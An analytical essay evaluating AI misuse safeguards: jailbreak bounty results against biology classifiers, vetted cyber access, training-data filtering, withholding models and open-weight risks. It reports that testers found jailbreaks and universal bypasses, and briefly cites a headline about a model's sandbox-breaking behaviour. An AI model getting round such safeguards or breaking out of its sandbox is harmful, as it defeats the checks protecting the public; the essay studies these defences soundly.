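The value of a safeguard against irreversible harm depends entirely on the share of misuse it prevents. Developers rely on four main methods, from most to least targeted: screening individual requests, giving dangerous capabilities only to vetted users, removing hazardous material from the training data, and withholding a model from general release. Most published figures on how well these methods work come from the developers themselves.

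### Classifiers for biological and chemical requests

A classifier here is a separate AI system that scores each exchange between a user and a model and stops the answer if the score is too high. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) give unusually detailed results for one such classifier in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. They all work at Anthropic, whose models the classifier protects.

The system has two stages. A probe, which is a simple formula applied to the model's internal activity as it writes, checks every exchange using almost no extra compute. It passes the most suspicious exchanges, about 5.5% of traffic, to a second classifier that is itself a language model. This classifier evaluates each answer together with the question, because an answer can look harmless on its own. A weighted average of the two scores then determines whether the system stops the answer.

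Anthropic offered rewards to testers who could find a jailbreak, a way to get a model to give answers its safeguards should block. The testers sought detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of the questions, each at least half as detailed as the answer from a model without safeguards.

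| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| Two stages without the probe | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Two stages with the probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 | 0.050% |

The final system has the lowest rate, but that rate is based on one discovered vulnerability. At the previous generation's rate, testers would find about 3.7 vulnerabilities on average in 198,000 attempts, and would find one or none about 12% of the time. The testers were also not the strongest possible attackers. With substantial effort and automated tools, experts outside the reward programme found universal jailbreaks, which work on most questions in a field, for the two-stage system without the probe. In about 1,700 hours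 of testing, nobody found an attack that made the final system answer all eight questions in comparable detail.

These rates don't measure the share of misuse that gets through. An attacker who finds a working jailbreak can use it again, so the rate per attempt mostly indicates how long the search takes. The single attack on the final system took 30 hours to find. That would discourage most casual misusers, but it might not deter someone prepared to spend months on a poison. Nobody knows what proportion of would-be poisoners would give up or lose their accounts before finding a jailbreak, but if nine in ten did, the classifier would stop 90% of the misuse, as the filter in the earlier examples does.

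Cunningham and colleagues also replayed about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attacks, and roughly 1.4% succeeded against the best version of the probe on its own. This is closer to a miss rate, but the attackers could not adapt to the new defence. A successful attack may also be less useful than open access. One kind of attack cut Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a difficult science test from 74% to 32%, and another cut it to 49%.

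The rate of false refusals is also hard to work out from the published figure. Anthropic ran the final system on a month of real traffic, and it would have refused 0.05% of requests, or one in 2,000, down from 0.38% for the version described in 2025. This figure combines correct and mistaken refusals, and most of the traffic has nothing to do with biology. If 1% of requests concerned biology and all the refusals were among them, the refusal rate for biology would be 5%. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the second classifier did, so scientists probably face more mistaken refusals than the average suggests.

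Government institutes in Britain and the United States, along with the research organisation FAR.AI, attacked various versions of the system. Cunningham and colleagues thank them, but the main results come from Anthropic's own programme.

### Broad classifiers on stronger models

Anthropic used much blunter classifiers when it released Claude Fable 5, a more capable model, in June 2026. In its own assessments, Anthropic found that Fable 5 could give significant help to someone developing a biological weapon. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company deliberately launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked. The alternative was to delay the whole model for weeks or months while the company refined the classifier.

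A mistaken block does less harm when the user still receives an answer from an older, less capable model, as blocked users do here. If that answer is worth 80% as much, a classifier that blocks 1% of legitimate use reduces the total value of legitimate use by only 0.2%. The second part of Anderljung and Hazell's Targetedness Ratio accounts for this. The loss is much greater for a researcher whose problem only the stronger model can solve.

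Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Fable 5's safeguards intervened in under 5% of sessions. That figure includes cybersecurity, and a session can contain many requests, so it cannot be compared with the 0.05% above. seconds0, an outside test of 120 questions, found that the launch version blocked harmless textbook questions, such as how long the body takes to restore an energy store after intense exercise. In programming tools, a block could also halt a longer automated job. The test is too small and informal to establish a rate, but it supports Anthropic's account of a very broad filter.

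Anthropic then narrowed the classifier twice. In August it rewrote the classifier's rules with help from outside experts and retrained it, and by its own measurements biology blocks fell by about 85%. In November it released Fable 5.2, and Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that biology blocks fell by about another 40% from Fable 5.1. If Fable 5.1 blocked as much as the August version, about 9% of the original blocks would remain (0.15 × 0.6).

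Most of the blocks that disappeared were on questions about symptoms, laboratory results and school biology. Fable 5.2 still blocks most biology research. In August, the blocked fields included virology, toxicology and the design of molecules, and Anthropic said that the model was not yet usable for professional drug development. As an example of why the line is hard to draw, Anthropic cites captopril, a treatment for high blood pressure that scientists developed by isolating toxic components of snake venom. The classifier is therefore a targeted safeguard for the public but a coarse one for toxicologists.

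Anthropic says the November safeguards are as robust as the previous ones. Outsiders can't easily check this, because the August and November figures measure how often the classifier intervened, not how much misuse it missed. Fewer blocks are an improvement only if misuse did not rise at the same time.

Claude Opus 5.5 has the same biology safeguards. In the model's *System Card* (2026), Anthropic judges that the model can help people make known chemical or biological weapons but not novel ones. The company reports no evidence of a critical jailbreak in cybersecurity, where it has set a temporarily wider safety margin while it works to reduce false alarms. Finding no critical jailbreak is reassuring, but it does not give a miss rate either.

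The card also reports tests of Opus 5.5 as an agent without the extra safeguards, including classifiers, that Anthropic applies in normal service. Of the models compared, it helped most often with harmless and ambiguous security tasks, but it also refused malicious requests least often. The model's own refusals are therefore a weaker barrier in these settings, so the separate safeguards have to stop more malicious requests.

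Some misuse can be detected only by looking at many requests together. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* describes accounts that Anthropic closed in 2026. The users had concealed where they were and what their work was for, and one had asked for help with a grant proposal to modify a virus. Such research can have legitimate purposes, and Anthropic could not tell whether the users meant harm. It closed the accounts because they combined sensitive work with concealment. An error rate is difficult to calculate, even for Anthropic, which holds the records, because these cases cannot be clearly classified as successes or false alarms.

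Anthropic's changes since June also show that a developer can adjust a classifier quickly, but the developer can't recall a dangerous answer once a user has received it.

### Vetted access to cyber capabilities

Because attackers and defenders often make the same requests in cybersecurity, developers have begun to check who the user is as well as what they ask for. OpenAI began a pilot of this approach with GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 (*Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber*). By April, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*, the company was expanding the program to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams. It also gave these users a version of its model trained to refuse fewer security requests.

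OpenAI was stricter in September with GPT-6 Astra, the first model to receive its highest cybersecurity rating, "Critical". Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports only a small group of testers would receive the most advanced features. An OpenAI spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the group included the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure, but the company declined to name the organisations. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says access will widen later through Daybreak Blue, its programme for defenders.

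Everyone else gets a version with stronger safeguards. The National CIO Review's *OpenAI’s Astra Model Reaches ‘Critical’ Cybersecurity Level* reports that Astra refused 91.5% of prohibited requests in OpenAI's jailbreak tests, while an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59%. The share that got through fell from 41% to 8.5%, a large improvement by OpenAI's own measure.

But an attacker can try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, at least one of ten attempts would succeed about 59% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, and a developer may notice the repetition and close the account. The refusal rate therefore matters less than how soon monitoring stops someone who keeps trying. OpenAI's test gives no figure for this.

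It is also uncertain how much these safeguards hinder legitimate users. OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards might mistake ordinary activity for misuse, but that warning doesn't show how often this happens. Anthropic says cybersecurity blocks fell by about 60% between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2. Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026) reports that, for users without special access, Opus 5.5 redirects most cybersecurity tasks to the older Opus 4.8.

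Anthropic offers its strongest cyber model, Mythos 5.2, through a verification programme. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, with strong safeguards in Fable and looser ones in Mythos. In Anthropic's test, Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 published software flaws, compared with 78.3% for Mythos 5.1. A defender whom Anthropic turns away cannot use Mythos 5.2 to find flaws that attackers may have found by other means.

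As a middle course, business customers outside the verification programme can use Mythos 5.2 through Claude Security, a product that scans code for weaknesses and tracks whether anyone has fixed them. Restricting the task instead of the person gives many defenders the model's main benefit without letting them ask it for anything they like.

Vetting works best for large, established organisations. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is open to select institutions that have service agreements with the company, and OpenAI considers their biosafety and security controls before admitting them. OpenAI concedes that its standard safeguards create "high friction" for some researchers with beneficial aims. An independent researcher or a small laboratory may have equally good reasons to use the model but no institution to vouch for them. Vetting can also be too slow for a company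 that first applies for access during a break-in.

Developers can withdraw access to a hosted model from one user or from everyone. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports an interruption that made the earlier Mythos 5 unavailable to customers. Anthropic later restored it for a set of US organisations, after the government lifted export controls and approved the move. The episode shows that a hosted model can become unavailable quickly, and that defenders who depend on one can lose access without having done anything wrong.

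A vetted user may still misuse the model, sell access or have their account stolen. By default, Anthropic keeps data from Mythos models for 30 days for safety monitoring, which helps it detect such cases. Neither company appears to have published how many impostors its checks catch, how many they admit, or how many honest applicants they reject.

### Removing hazardous training data

Classifiers and vetting leave dangerous knowledge in the model and are meant to control who can access it. A developer can instead filter the training data so that the model never acquires that knowledge. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested this on open-weight models by removing text related to biological threats before training.

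The filtered models scored much lower than unfiltered ones on tests that stand in for knowledge of biological threats. When they had to complete a statement without multiple-choice options, they did no better than chance. Their general abilities hardly changed. The study compared filtering with circuit breaking, a method that alters a trained model to disrupt harmful answers. Both had similarly small side effects, but filtering resisted one type of automated attack better on average.

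These results are encouraging, but the tests measured a proxy for dangerous knowledge, so they don't show how much filtering would hinder someone trying to produce a weapon. A user could also give the model documents that contain the missing facts, and a model that reasons well might use them. Filtering may protect less as models get better at searching and reading.

Data removal doesn't cause false refusals in the usual sense. The model knows less, so a user may get a poor answer without realising why. The loss also affects every user, including an approved antidote researcher whom a classifier could exempt. Whether this matters depends on how narrowly the developer can filter. The small effect on general ability is weak evidence of the effect on toxicology or virology, because those subjects make up a tiny part of a general test.

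Data filtering is also slower to undo than a classifier. A developer who removed too much data has to train the model further or keep a second, unfiltered version for approved users, which would need its own access controls.

### Withholding a model

In April 2026, Anthropic decided not to make Claude Mythos Preview generally available because its capabilities had increased so much. It gave a limited set of partners vetted access for defensive cybersecurity. For everyone else, the restriction was a coarse safeguard because it blocked writing, teaching and ordinary programming along with any attacks.

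Someone without access can't jailbreak a withheld model, but other risks remain, such as theft of the weights or misuse by a partner. Nobody can observe the attacks that withholding Mythos Preview prevented, because we can't see what would have happened if Anthropic had released it in April.

The complete restriction lasted about two months. On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5, which it describes as a model of the same class, to the general public. It also extended its partner programme to around 150 more organisations in more than fifteen countries. Anthropic had planned to use what it learned from Mythos Preview in later releases and their safeguards, which is how withholding can have quasi-option value. The public could not use the model during those two months, but withholding it did not commit Anthropic to anything.

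Fable 5's blanket ban on biology questions, like the removal of all chemistry knowledge in the earlier example, was very coarse within one field but left most other work unaffected. Releasing the model with this ban would still be worse than withholding it if too many attackers could get around the ban.

### Why published weights change the choice

When a developer publishes a model's weights, it loses nearly all of these controls. Users run the model on their own computers and can leave out the classifier. The developer can't see their requests, move a dangerous question to a weaker model, or close an account. The published model may still refuse some requests, but anyone with the weights can retrain it to comply.

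Publishing a model's weights also makes any weakness discovered later permanent. Suppose someone finds a way round the model's safeguards on the first day of the year. If the model is hosted and the developer notices and fixes the problem within a week, misusers can exploit it for about 2% of the year. If the weights are public, they can exploit it all year, because the developer can release a better version but can't make anyone delete the old one.

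Removing hazardous data from training is the main exception, because every copy of the model then lacks that knowledge. *Deep Ignorance* presents filtering as a way to build tamper-resistant safeguards into open-weight models. The resistance is only partial, since someone with the weights, enough computing power and the missing texts could try to teach the model what its developer left out. A developer should therefore test a filtered model against that kind of further training before publishing it, because published weights can't be recalled.

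Withholding a closed model keeps a dangerous ability from misusers only until another company publishes the weights of a model with the same ability. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated that the best open models trailed the best closed ones by about a year in late 2024 and, on a broader index, by about three months in October 2025. Both estimates concern general ability and predate the models of 2026. The lag could be longer for biology, especially if developers of open models filter their training data, or shorter for tasks that resemble ordinary programming.

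The lag before an equivalent open model appears can change the earlier comparison between a filter and withdrawal, in which withdrawal was the better choice if the misuse would cause more than 99,000 in harm. If that harm would occur evenly over a year and the open model appears after three months, three-quarters of it can still happen despite withdrawal. The threshold then rises to 99,000 ÷ 0.25 = 396,000. With a lag of a year, it stays at 99,000.

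That calculation assumes that legitimate users can't switch to the open model. If they can switch as easily as misusers, they also lose only three months of use under withdrawal. Both sides of the comparison then shrink by three-quarters, and the switching point returns to 99,000. A short lag therefore makes the choice between a filter and withholding less important, because both groups can use the open model after the third month either way, but it doesn't always favour the filter.

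Withholding for three months can still be worthwhile if defenders use the time, which Toner calls an adaptation buffer, to repair flaws in their software. The same delay is worth less in biology, where defences take longer to build and nobody can develop and distribute a new antidote in three months.

### How much help the models give

A safeguard can prevent only the harm that a model adds, so it matters whether AI helps novices do dangerous laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), by Hong and colleagues, reports the largest public randomised trial of this question. Earlier laboratory studies were rare, and most were either short or pilots with ten or fewer participants.

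The researchers randomly assigned 153 novices to work with or without help from language models. They registered their analysis plan before they knew who was in which group, and independent judges assessed the results. In the group with AI help, 5.2% completed the core sequence of laboratory tasks, compared with 6.6% in the group without it.

With about 76 people in each group, these percentages represent four and five people. A rough 95% interval for the difference in completion rates with AI runs from a decrease of 9 percentage points to an increase of 6. The trial is therefore good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn most novices into competent laboratory workers. But it doesn't rule out that they nearly doubled a low success rate, which could matter a great deal for a harm as grave as an epidemic.

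The trial also provides little evidence about trained scientists or newer models. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi quotes Anthropic's November 2026 system card on an exercise in which teams with relevant expertise used Mythos 5.2. In a task on bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria), 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without it would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for those produced with Opus 5.5.

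This suggests that the models save experts a lot of time, at least when writing reports. But the participants did no laboratory work, and no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model also overestimated how new its ideas were and cited research of little relevance. The figures come from the developer, and the participants' belief that they needed the model is weaker evidence than a comparison with a group that didn't have it.

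Epoch AI found that models now get close to perfect scores on most public multiple-choice tests of biological risk. When two models score near the maximum, the test can't show which is more dangerous. These tests also never measured whether a person could carry out the work.

### Measurements that are still missing

The residual-harm threshold shows why these gaps matter. If legitimate use is worth U, and a filter blocks a share b of it and misses a share m of misuse, withdrawal is better once the harm exceeds U(1 − b)/m. With U at 10,000 and b at 1%, as in the earlier example, the threshold changes greatly with m:

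| Share of misuse missed | Harm above which withdrawal is better |
|---|---|
| 41% | About 24,000 |
| 10% | 99,000 |
| 8.5% | About 116,000 |
| 1.4% | About 707,000 |

The first and third shares match the results of OpenAI's refusal tests for GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra, and the last matches the share of recorded attacks that got past Anthropic's probe. None measures the share of real misuse that would succeed. A developer who expected a harm of 300,000 would keep the model online if that share were 1.4% and withdraw it if it were 8.5%.

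Estimating that share would require testing the whole system, not only the classifier. Independent testers could each receive the same budget and a fixed number of hours to attack a model in normal service, with account monitoring switched on, and then report what proportion of them succeeded before the developer stopped them. That proportion would not show how many real attackers have such skill or patience, but it would be much closer to m than a rate per request.

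False refusals should be measured separately for each field. A developer could remove private details from a sample of blocked requests, let outside biologists and security professionals judge them, and publish the share of legitimate requests blocked in toxicology, virology or malware analysis. This share wouldn't measure the value of those requests, and nobody has published a good estimate of how much useful work these blocks delay.

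The harm is the least certain quantity. OpenAI's definition of severe harm shows the scale of harm that developers worry about, but not how likely a given model is to cause it. A larger trial with current models and participants of different skill levels would reduce this uncertainty. The trial would have to use harmless stand-ins for the dangerous steps, so there would still be some doubt about how well success in it predicts success with a real weapon.
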